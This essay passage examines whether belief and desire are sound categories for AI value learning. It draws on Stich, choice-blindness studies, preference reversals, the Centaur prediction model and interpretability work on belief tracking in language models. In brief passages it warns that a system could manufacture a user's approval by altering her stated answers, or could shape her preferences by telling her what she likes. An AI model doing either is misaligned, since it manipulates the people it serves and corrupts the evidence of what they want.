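Stephen Stich had a different worry, about what we do when we say what someone believes. *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (Stich 1983) describes Mrs T, a woman who once worked for his family. President McKinley's assassination shocked her as a young woman, and she talked about it for decades. In old age she lost her memory. Shortly before her death she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but not whether he was dead, what an assassination was, or whether she herself had died. Almost everyone Stich asked said she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated.

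Suppose the disease had erased the memories around this one but left it intact, so that it would work as before if the others were restored. The memory itself has not changed, but people no longer count it as the same belief. Other cases have no clear answer. Imagine scientists centuries from now who have a very different theory of hydrogen and say that the *Hindenburg* exploded because it was full of hydrogen. When Stich asked whether they would share our belief, people tended to say both yes and no.

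In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of the same book, Stich explains these reactions. When we say that someone believes something, we compare their mental state to the one we would express in those words. The comparison works well for people who resemble us and becomes vaguer the less they do. Stich concludes that a science of the mind should not rely on a category that depends so much on who is describing whom.

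For value learning, this means that a belief–desire model needs a standard of comparison as well as a person to describe. If a system describes people in the terms its designers would use of each other, its labels will be least reliable for young children, people with dementia and people from distant cultures, many of whom can't easily correct it. There may be no answer to whether Mrs T believes that her tablets are for her heart. But a carer could answer whether she can say what they are for, whether she will take them, and whether she would be upset to miss one. A system looking after her would do better to represent these separately.

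Stich also used an argument about duplicates. Suppose an exact copy of Stich lives on a distant planet and says "Eisenhower played golf". The copy is talking about a different man, so by ordinary standards it has a different belief, although the two brains are identical. Stich thought that a psychology of behaviour should treat identical brains alike, and therefore should not use the ordinary notion of belief. However, Hewson tested people's judgements and found that they favoured a narrower notion of belief than Stich had attributed to them. That weakens the argument from duplicates, but not the case of Mrs T, where the change is inside her head. Stich later pointed out that his official thesis, that serious psychology should avoid the notions of belief and desire, does not entail that beliefs and desires don't exist.

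### A network with no separate beliefs

Folk psychology treats beliefs as separate items that a person can gain or lose one at a time. For example, someone could wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Folk psychology also assumes that one belief or desire can cause an action while another plays no part. In an example from Ramsey and colleagues, Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both at her office. If she goes there, folk psychology allows that she could have gone because of only one of these desires, even if the other would have been enough on its own.

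Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network to show how a mind could lack separate beliefs. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right outputs for two statements that were not in the training set, "cats have legs" (true) and "cats have scales" (false).

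The network stored all this in 73 numbers: 64 connections from the inputs to the hidden units, four from the hidden units to the output, and five adjustments to individual units. Every answer drew on many of these numbers, and each number helped to store many statements. When the researchers trained a second network on the same statements plus "fish have eggs", it differed from the first throughout, and none of the differences corresponded to the new statement. It made no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs' fur had played a part in its answer about cats. Ramsey and colleagues argue that if human memory works like this, nothing in the brain is a belief in the everyday sense.

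Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that human memory actually works like this. Critics suggested that a belief might be the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives a statement. Ramsey and colleagues answered that people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas the pattern lasts only as long as the input. Another suggestion was that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But these dispositions all depend on the same connections, so one can't be active while another is inactive. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone discovered that such networks store statements separately in some hidden way.

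Researchers have since found some evidence of this in much larger networks. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made a small calculated change to one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while most of its other answers stayed the same. But Cohen and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that such edits often don't change the model's answers about facts that follow from the new one. Although the edited item is more separate than anything in the 1990 network, it doesn't behave like a belief that someone has understood.

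Another reply is that folk psychology makes no claim about how the brain stores things. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, by Frances Egan, defends a reading of this kind, which the network argument does not affect. Value learning can mostly accept this reading. If the research assistant is ill, a helpful system should tell Alice before she sets out and remind her that she can still send her e-mail. It can do this without knowing which desire would have caused her to go.

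### Reasons made up on the spot

Even if people have desires, they may not know what those desires are. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed the swap at once in 13% of these rounds, and in no more than 26% when counting everyone who later said they had suspected something.

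Most people went on to explain a choice they had not made. One said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked was not wearing any. Explanations of real and false choices were about equally emotional, specific and confident. This suggests that people may produce their explanations in the same way when nobody is tricking them, although an explanation made up afterwards can still be true.

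The researchers call this effect choice blindness, and it also occurs with moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a survey of moral opinions and secretly reversed two of the statements after they had answered. When participants read their answers back, 69% missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in another laboratory, also found choice blindness with a computerised version of the face experiment. The effect is well supported for quick choices between similar options and for some opinions, but nobody expects it to extend to someone's choice of spouse.

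People can also contradict themselves without being tricked. Experiments on preference reversal ask people to compare a safe bet, such as an 8/9 chance of $4, with a long shot, such as a 1/9 chance of $40. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) found that people chose the safe bet 71% of the time but put a higher price on the long shot 67% of the time. In at least 38% of cases, then, the choice and the price must have contradicted each other. A system serving these people would give them the long shot if it learned from their prices and the safe bet if it learned from their choices. The economists Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the effect, but they still found it when they paid people real money.

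Evidence that arbitrary numbers shape preferences is less secure. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) tried a manipulation similar to the one with social security numbers and found only very weak effects on what people would pay for goods and none on gambles.

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater argues from findings like these that the brain improvises beliefs and desires as they are needed, rather than drawing on a hidden store of them, as we feel it does. On this view, there is no hidden fact about what someone really wanted, just as there is no fact about what Anna Karenina really wanted beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks people remain recognisably themselves because they improvise from memories of what they thought and did before.

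The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Preference reversals are systematic, and psychologists predicted them from the idea that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. Something stable produces the answers, even if it isn't a ranking of bets. And a person who makes up a reason for preferring one face may still have a settled wish not to be lonely. Chater could say that this wish is also a long line of precedents, but a value-learning system can treat those precedents as a desire if there are enough of them and they are consistent enough.

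A more practical danger is that telling a user what she likes may help to make it true. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) found that people who accepted the wrong photograph tended to prefer that face when they chose again, as the regulative view would also predict. If a system told its user what she likes and then learned from her next choice, it would treat the effect of its own statement as evidence that the statement was correct.

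### What could a system learn instead?

One proposal is to learn from the brain's reward machinery. The system would estimate signals that mark experiences as good or bad, which researchers call valence, or signals that drive people towards things. One kind can be present without the other. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, described rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats would starve unless someone fed them, but they made the same expressions of pleasure as before when they tasted sugar. The opposite may have happened in the smoker, so that the sight of a lighter draws him strongly towards a cigarette he barely enjoys. A system that followed the pull would keep supplying him with cigarettes, while one that followed the pleasure might find him something he enjoys more.

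Steiner accepts that the brain may well rate most decisions on a single scale of valence, but denies that valence is what we mean by human values. He thinks values belong to the more abstract description that people give of each other, and that valence is one of the things underlying that description. For example, a smoker can know exactly how good a cigarette feels and still want to stop.

Some writers on alignment treat reward only as evidence about values. For example, someone who feels sick at the thought of eating ant larvae may decide that the feeling comes from a general aversion to insects, and that they have no real objection to the dish. This view is more plausible, but it requires the system to decide which feelings are evidence of a person's values and which to discount. Systems that infer desires from actions face the same problem when they try to separate desire from error.

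Predictive processing would be a bigger departure from the belief-desire model. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its own sensations and tries to reduce the mismatch between prediction and reality. It can revise the prediction, which is roughly what happens when someone sees that a window is open. It can also act to make the prediction come true, as when a cold person's brain predicts being warm and the person closes the window. A want would then be a kind of prediction that the brain fulfils instead of revising. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain*, object that a theory with only predictions loses the distinction between how we take the world to be and how we want it to be, and leaves important parts of behaviour unexplained.

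Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active Inference Models Do Not Contradict Folk Psychology*, reply that the mathematics keeps the distinction under other names. In active inference, the branch of the theory that deals with decisions, an agent picks the plan with the lowest value of a quantity G. In simplified form,

G(plan) = −(expected information gain) − E[ln P(o)]

P(o) is a fixed probability that encodes how strongly the agent prefers the outcome o. The average E uses different probabilities, those of each outcome if the agent follows the plan. Suppose P gives 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold. The difference between their natural logarithms is about 2.2, so the agent behaves as if warmth were worth 2.2 more units of utility than cold. If closing the window raises the chance of warmth from 0.2 to 0.8, it lowers G by 0.6 × 2.2, or about 1.3. The 0.2 and 0.8 function as beliefs,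 and the 0.9 and 0.1 function as desires.

Smith and colleagues accept that models of simple movement may need nothing like desire. For decisions, though, a system that adopted this theory would end up with a belief–desire model plus a term for curiosity. It would also face the same difficulty as before, because the smoker's brain may "predict" a cigarette every evening with great confidence, whether or not he is glad of it.

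Jan Kulveit applied predictive processing to alignment in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). Kulveit pictures the mind as many interacting parts with their own predictions, and what a person says or does as the outcome of a kind of negotiation between them. A system could try to serve that outcome, the parts, or the whole process that combines them. Kulveit warns that carefully chosen questions could activate different parts. The smoker's answer to a question about his evening may come from a different part than his answer to a question about his daughter. This theory helps explain why his answers conflict, but it doesn't provide a way to decide which of them to act on.

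Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest that human values combine emotional systems we share with other mammals, human powers of thought, and a long history of culture. They draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven such emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. An AI that began with these would predict that people look after their children, want company and avoid pain. This would help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the AI would be much less likely to conclude that the smoker hates his dinner and his daughter's phone calls.

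It would be much less help in deciding whether he should keep a promise or become a vegetarian. It also gives no guidance on when to side with an emotion, since people are often ashamed of their rage and sometimes proud of overcoming their fear. The science is also disputed. Lisa Feldman Barrett and others doubt that each emotion has a dedicated circuit, and Sarma, Hay and Adam Safron (2018) themselves called for a programme to replicate the main findings before anyone builds on them.

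Researchers could also let the data determine the categories. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) gave 522 people many laboratory tasks and questionnaires related to self-control. They looked for the fewest dimensions that would account for the differences between people, and found five in the tasks and 12 in the questionnaires. The two sets were only weakly related, and the researchers concluded that self-regulation is not a coherent construct.

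This is awkward for any model that uses a single number for weakness of will to explain the smoker's behaviour. But the same study gives eliminativists little support. The questionnaires, in which people described themselves in ordinary words, modestly predicted outcomes in their lives, while the tasks mostly did not. The new dimensions also describe how people differ from one another. Learning that the smoker is more impatient than 80% of people would improve a model of how he plans, but it would not show what he wants to achieve.

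### Weeds and witches

Even if neuroscientists agreed that "desire" is a poor scientific category, it wouldn't follow that an AI system should stop trying to give people what they want. Botanists have no use for the category of weeds, because a weed is a plant that a gardener doesn't want there. But a gardening robot that worked only with species would be useless for weeding. Churchland himself says that eliminating folk psychology would not end our concern with norms, although we would have to rebuild them at a deeper level.

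Some everyday categories do need to be abandoned. If villagers ask for protection from a woman they believe used witchcraft to make their cattle sick, a helper should examine the cattle and leave the woman alone. Calling her a witch makes a false claim about what caused the sickness, whereas calling a plant a weed makes no claim about its inner workings.

People use the word "want" in both ways. Saying that the ticket buyer wants to be told the odds may mean little more than that she would be glad to know them and would stand by that later. A system could rely on this even if nothing in her brain corresponds neatly to the desire. If the smoker says he smokes because, deep down, he wants to punish himself, he is making a claim about a hidden cause, and he could easily be wrong, as the man who liked earrings was.

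Every proposed replacement also needs something like the first kind of want. A system can learn more about how a person works from reward signals, predictions, shared emotions and measured traits, but someone still has to decide which of them it should serve, and the person concerned is the natural judge. She has to approve of something under a description she understands, so her approval already resembles a desire in the everyday sense. Her approval is also easy to manufacture. In the moral survey, a system that altered people's answers and then asked them to confirm the new ones would have succeeded more often than not.

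## How well can people be predicted without these categories?

Someone who thinks beliefs and desires are the wrong categories can build a model of people without them and see how well it predicts. Researchers have done this on a large scale, mostly with people's choices in psychology experiments. Models with no labelled mental states have usually predicted better than specialised theories, though there is some dispute about why.

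### Thirteen thousand gambles

Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, trained a neural network on people's answers to about 13,000 problems like choosing between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £40. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, report that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

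This result counts only partly against the everyday categories. Prospect theory, probably the best-known theory of such choices, resembles the belief–desire model, because it says that a gamble's appeal depends on how much the person values each prize, which is something like a desire, and how much weight they give to its probability, which is something like a belief. The network recovered the theory's S-shaped value curve, on which each extra pound won or lost matters less than the one before. But it also showed that the value people assign to an outcome depends on its context in ways that no theory had captured. If so, a value learner can't just store a single number for how much someone wants £40, because it also has to take into account what else was on offer.

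### One model for 160 experiments

The gambling network could predict only gambles. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a single model meant to predict people's choices in any experiment that a researcher can describe in words. The researchers turned the records of 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, into written transcripts. Each transcript contains the instructions, followed by everything one participant saw and did, in order. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices. They gave it no labelled variables for beliefs or desires, but Meta had already trained Llama on a vast amount of text, much of which explains people in those terms.

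Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. A model that gave the actual choice a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, one that guesses evenly between two options scores 0.69, and one that gave the actual choice 0.2 scores 1.61.

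| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A model would score 0.44 if it gave each choice people made a probability of 64%, and 0.56 if it gave each one 57%. Centaur's advantage on any one choice is therefore modest, but with new participants it beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It could also still predict people's choices when the researchers replaced a story about spaceships looking for treasure with one about magic carpets.

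The specialised models are theories of particular tasks, such as prospect theory for gambles, and many include something like the reward a person expects from each option. They are not general belief–desire models like the one in the food-truck study, so Centaur's better performance is only indirect evidence against models of that kind.

The comparison also favoured Centaur in some ways. Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model one set of parameters for all participants. Psychologists normally fit these models to each person separately, and *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that sharing parameters puts the models at a disadvantage. For the altered tasks, the specialised models had to use parameters from the most similar experiment in the training data. This may explain why the specialised model scored 0.98 on the task with three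 options, where pure guessing would score 1.10.

Centaur could adjust to each person's habits as the transcript went on. In two experiments, one using Peterson and colleagues' gambles, Binz and colleagues made it predict each response without seeing the earlier ones. It then only matched the specialised models.

### Reading the task or reading the habit

Someone who has pressed the left key nine times in a row will probably press it again, and you can predict this without understanding the experiment. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even when they removed the psychological task from the transcript. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when they removed the earlier choices.

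Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. They altered the transcripts in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the rest of the transcript. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J", whatever came before or after. Centaur again beat the specialised models on all four tasks, although a model that obeyed the order would have predicted people very badly.
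- They deleted everything except the person's choices. Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks.

Centaur did significantly better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones, so it made some use of the information missing from those. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

I think the false instruction is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Centaur was meant to predict a participant's choices, and the transcript showed that the participant kept pressing other keys. An intelligent human reader would also conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction. The result when Centaur was given only the choices is more damaging, because it then had no task to understand.

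Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on eight smaller models that they had trained on Centaur's data. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived when they removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments:

R = (ln k − altered score) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for guessing. R is 1 if the model's loss is zero and 0 if it does no better than guessing. Without the instructions, the average R was 0.84. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what people saw and were told with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", it fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. When they left little more than the choices, it was −0.26.

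These results suggest that the models normally use the content of the experiment and that Xie and Zhu's shortcut works only on some tasks. It did work on the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu had examined, as Oh and Gobet confirmed. But vague transcripts are also unlike anything in the training data, which may explain some of the loss. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Predicting a choice and behaving like a person

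Even a model that uses the right information may be unable to behave like the person it predicts. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the rates swap halfway through without warning. A model that predicts players will repeat their last choice will usually be right. But a simulated player that mostly repeated its last choice would tend to stay with the machine that started out better long after the swap.

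Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game by feeding its own choices back to it. It responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. A version of Llama without Centaur's training predicted the choices less well but adapted better when it played. The choices in this comparison came from a simulated learner, not people. But Centaur also differed from human players in a task about when to explore, and it made more mistakes than people in a card-sorting task outside its training data.

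Binz and colleagues had reported a better result on the exploration task. In their simulations, Centaur scored about as well as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and was about as willing to explore uncertain options. Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had six choices left than when it had one. The two results are compatible, since a model can match people's scores without making choices the way they do.

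This matters for a system that plans ahead. To decide whether hiding the smoker's cigarettes would help him, it would have to predict weeks of his evenings without seeing his actual choices and correcting its mistakes along the way.

Other critics object that Centaur doesn't have human limits. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". They think it could probably fit almost any data with some regularity, including data from creatures whose memories became easier to recall as time passed. A serious theory of human memory would rule such creatures out. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, complain that it isn't constrained by even the most basic limits of human cognition. O'Grady (2025) reports that critics found it could recall far more digits than a person could and respond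 with superhuman speed. A system that relied on such a model might badly overestimate how much of a doctor's advice a patient would remember.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* against inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like answers, which they call the "ascription fallacy". They found that other language models could predict choices in one of Centaur's main tasks about as well as Centaur did, without training on the task, using only retrieved information about how it worked.

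A value learner doesn't need a theory of cognition for its own sake, so Orr and colleagues' complaint matters less for value learning than for psychology. The wrong limits are a more serious problem, because they may not affect the score until a person's situation changes.

Later tests confirm that the accuracy of these models depends on how familiar the experiment is. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger collection of about 26 million responses from 208,000 people. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur still predicted better than the model it was built from, though the improvement was fairly small. Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. But on 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of their 14 trained models beat the best language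 model without such training. They consider their models useful mainly for estimating how predictable people are in the experiments the models were trained on.

The 2026 study also found that training a raw language model to be an assistant made it worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. Adding details about a participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, made almost no difference to predictions of that person's choices, perhaps because the transcripts already included their earlier choices in the session.

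### From a black box to a readable rule

Researchers can also use a black box to find a theory that people can read. In a case study, Binz and colleagues examined an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, had each rated every product as good (1) or bad (0).

The researchers first used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices. The explanation was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the best expert. This rule predicted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. On a measure that penalises both poor predictions and extra parameters, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 (lower is better).

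Binz and colleagues then examined the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a better expert liked it. People were evidently weighing up the number of ratings and the quality of the experts at the same time. The researchers therefore gave each expert's rating a weight of

w × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − w) × (1, 1, 1, 1),

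where the first list favours the better experts, the second treats them all alike, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that they estimated for each person.

Suppose the ratings for product A are 1, 0, 0, 1 and those for product B are 0, 1, 1, 1. B has three good ratings and A has two, so the first rule predicts B. The new rule predicts A if w is above 0.8, meaning that the person trusts the best expert much more than the others. This rule fits on one line, yet it scored 71.7 on this task, slightly better than Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters. The researchers designed the rule after looking at some of these choices, so a test on a new group of people would be more convincing.

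Another approach is to make the black box small enough to understand. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used networks that carry only a few numbers forward from one choice to the next. In games where animals learn which action brings a reward, networks that carried one to four numbers predicted choices better than more than 30 versions of the classical models. For people, the best networks carried five to 20 numbers, but even networks with two to four beat classical models of the same size.

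Ji-An and colleagues found that a small network needed between 500 and 3,000 choices from one animal to predict better than the classical models, but their human participants had made only 150 to 200 each. They therefore trained a large network on all the participants and then trained a small one to match its predictions for each person.

They could then plot how each result changed the numbers inside a small network. In one monkey's network, when an action brought no reward, its value drifted towards the value of the other action, rather than towards zero as in a standard model. When the researchers added this drift to a classical model, that model predicted nearly as well as the network.

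Ji-An and colleagues also track a preference, which they define as L = ln(P(A₁)/P(A₂)), where A₁ and A₂ are the two actions. If L is 2.2, the animal will choose A₁ about 90% of the time. A preference in this sense implies much less than a desire, because an animal that wants what A₁ brings and one that chooses A₁ out of habit can have the same L.

### Who should get the kidney?

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to learn the rules that individuals use for moral decisions. Participants saw descriptions of two patients and chose which should receive a kidney. The model assumes that a person first simplifies each fact about a patient and then adds up the results:

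P(patient 1) = logistic(Σ [hᵢ(patient 1) − hᵢ(patient 2)])

Each h is a curve, learned from the person's choices, that shows how much one fact counts. If someone cares only whether a patient has any dependents, the curve for number of dependents jumps between zero and one and is flat after that. In the model, one fact can also change how much another counts.

In each of two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, the new model predicted 90% of choices correctly. Ordinary logistic regression, which has to use straight lines, predicted 90% and 89% correctly, so accuracy alone gives little reason to choose between them. But the new model also found patterns that logistic regression missed. For one participant, P4, it found that a patient having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one. The years a patient would gain from the transplant mattered to P4 only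 if the patient had no dependents.

Cousins and colleagues also tested the model on simulated people whose rules they had written. For example, it recovered the rule that a patient gets an extra point after more than six years on the waiting list. This is better evidence than the P4 result that the curves can reveal someone's real rule, because nobody knows for certain what rule P4 was using.

Cousins and colleagues suggest that accurate prediction may be enough for online recommendations, but that medical and other moral decisions need models that reason as people do. When a system chooses who gets a kidney, there is no agreed right answer to check its choice against, so people have to be able to examine its reasons.

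The readable variables in all three projects are mostly rules of thumb and habits of learning, such as how far to trust the best expert, where a value drifts after a disappointment, and whether a second dependent counts. The kidney curves come closest to desires, but P4's rule could have two explanations. P4 may believe that one child's need for a parent matters as much as two children's. Or P4 may have been comparing many patients quickly and found it easier to check for any dependents than to count them. A system that allocated kidneys on P4's behalf should keep the rule in the first case and probably correct it in the second.

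### What a prediction score measures

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even a perfect score would not show which explanation of P4 is right. Real scores are also limited because, in many of these experiments, the instructions give people a goal, such as collecting points or choosing the better product. A model can then predict them well by learning how they pursue that goal. This is useful knowledge about the planner, but it gives little evidence that the model could work out what the same people want outside the experiment.

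An average score, like the overall records of Ella's two interpreters, counts every choice equally, however much it matters to the person. Suppose a model gives the smoker a 99% chance of smoking each evening, and he smokes on 99 evenings out of 100. Its average score is about 0.06, which would look much better than Centaur's 0.44. But the evening it got wrong may be the one when he tried to quit, and a system meant to help him would learn more from that evening than from the rest.

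Prediction scores are more useful as a check on belief–desire models. If a black box predicts the lottery-ticket buyer much better than a model of her beliefs and desires does, the belief–desire model is missing something about her. Its designers could follow Binz and colleagues and examine the cases that only the black box predicted correctly. They might find that she never buys a ticket on Fridays when a certain colleague is on holiday, and so discover that she buys as part of an office syndicate. They would still have to ask her whether she enjoys the syndicate or would be glad of an excuse to leave it.

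## Do language models learn these categories without being told to?

If beliefs and desires make people easier to predict, a black box that predicts people well might learn those categories by itself. Language models offer a way to check, because developers first train them only to predict the next word of a text, and nobody labels what the people in it believe or want. If such a model still formed something like the category of belief and used it to predict what people do, that would count against Steiner's suspicion that a good predictor will describe people in a way no human would recognise. It would also support Armstrong's optimistic scenario, in which a system needs only a few labelled examples to work out the rest.

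The test is imperfect because people wrote the text that language models learn from. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, point out that the plot of Little Red Riding Hood depends on what the girl doesn't know about the wolf. They suggest that fairy tales, novels and film scripts work as large training sets for theory of mind. A language model therefore gets the categories from us, so it can't show whether a predictor trained only on people's movements would develop them. The same is true of Centaur, which began as a language model.

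A language model could also learn the vocabulary of belief and desire without using it to predict any action. Similarly, a sceptic who has read hundreds of horoscopes could write a convincing one without using it to plan the week.

### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers use probes to look for beliefs in a network. A probe is a simple formula trained to read a fact from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a well-known example in which Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network saw only lists of moves, but a probe could read the position of every piece from its activations.

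A probe can find information that the network never uses, and a complicated enough probe may even compute the position itself. Li and colleagues therefore also changed the activations to match a slightly different board, and the network began to predict moves that were legal on that board. This change in its predictions is evidence that the network uses the information, which a probe alone can't provide. Nanda and colleagues later found that the network recorded each square as "mine" or "yours", not as black or white, a categorization its makers did not expect.

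In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both methods to look for beliefs. In one of their stories, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers gave a small language model, Mistral-7B, the story followed by a statement about which milk was in the pitcher. They trained probes on the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads were no better than chance at detecting whether Noor would believe it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

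The researchers then pushed the activations of the best heads in the direction that the probes associated with the character believing a false statement. Mistral's accuracy about characters' false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while random pushes made almost no difference. Its accuracy about true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%, but it got both versions of a story right much more often.

A second model, DeepSeek-7B, improved from 47% to 74% on false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The share of stories it got right in both versions barely changed, from 37% to 38%. The intervention clearly changed DeepSeek's answers, but it seems to have made the model more likely to attribute false beliefs to everyone, without making it better at telling who had one.

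Zhu and colleagues also asked what the characters would do. For characters with false beliefs, the push raised Mistral's accuracy only from 30% to 41%, even with probes trained for this question.

### Whose drink is it?

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps by which larger models answer such questions. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". The researchers gave the model a second story, in which Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. They then copied activations from the end of the second prompt to the same place in the first.

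Copying activations from the last layers of Llama-3-70B changed the answer to "tea", as expected. Copying them from somewhat earlier layers changed it to "beer", which was wrong for both questions. Those earlier activations evidently contained something like an instruction to fetch the first drink in the story, rather than the drink itself. The first drink was tea in the second story and beer in the first. The model had linked each character to an object and a drink by their order of appearance, and it looked up the drink only when a question required it. If the story said that one character could see the other, the model did a further lookup that added what the second character had done.

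A model that merely repeated familiar phrases about belief would probably not behave this way. However, the stories were very simple, and Prakash and colleagues studied only those whose questions the model had answered correctly.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found a similar separation in three families of smaller models. They told a model that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red. One set of activations held a colour, and another, at the end of the question, selected between Anna's belief and reality. Replacing the second set switched the model's answer between the real colour and the colour Anna believed the cup to be, every time. In one model, removing the part that selects Anna's belief reduced accuracy about her belief from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no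 difference.

The same study shows how a probe can mislead researchers about where to look for a distinction. A probe of the activations at a colour word could tell perfectly whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But the activations there that controlled the answer did not distinguish the two. Changing them affected answers about Anna and answers about reality roughly equally.

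### Beliefs, photographs and copies

These experiments show that some language models keep what a character thinks separate from what is true, but not that the models have a category of belief, since many things other than beliefs can also be out of date. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared three examples. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and then the owner moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the second, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. In the third, Python code copies a list and then changes the original. In each case, the model has to report the old value and ignore the current one.

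The researchers measured how much each attention head in Qwen2.5-14B contributed to detecting that something was out of date. The pattern of contributions for beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with the one for photographs and 0.90 with the one for code. They also calculated how activations changed when a photograph was out of date, and added that change to the activations while the model processed text about Alice. This shifted the answers about her belief slightly more than a change calculated from stories about beliefs did. The change calculated from code had about three-quarters of the effect. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The change calculated from beliefs had only 36% as much effect on answers about code as the change calculated from code.

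Brain-imaging studies have mostly found that one region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no such region in the language model, although they don't rule one out. A defender of folk psychology could fairly say that a belief is a kind of record that may be out of date, so a model that treats it as one has captured something important about beliefs. But in folk psychology, a belief also combines with a desire to produce an action. Photographs don't do this, so a mechanism that works equally well for them can't be the part that combines beliefs with desires.

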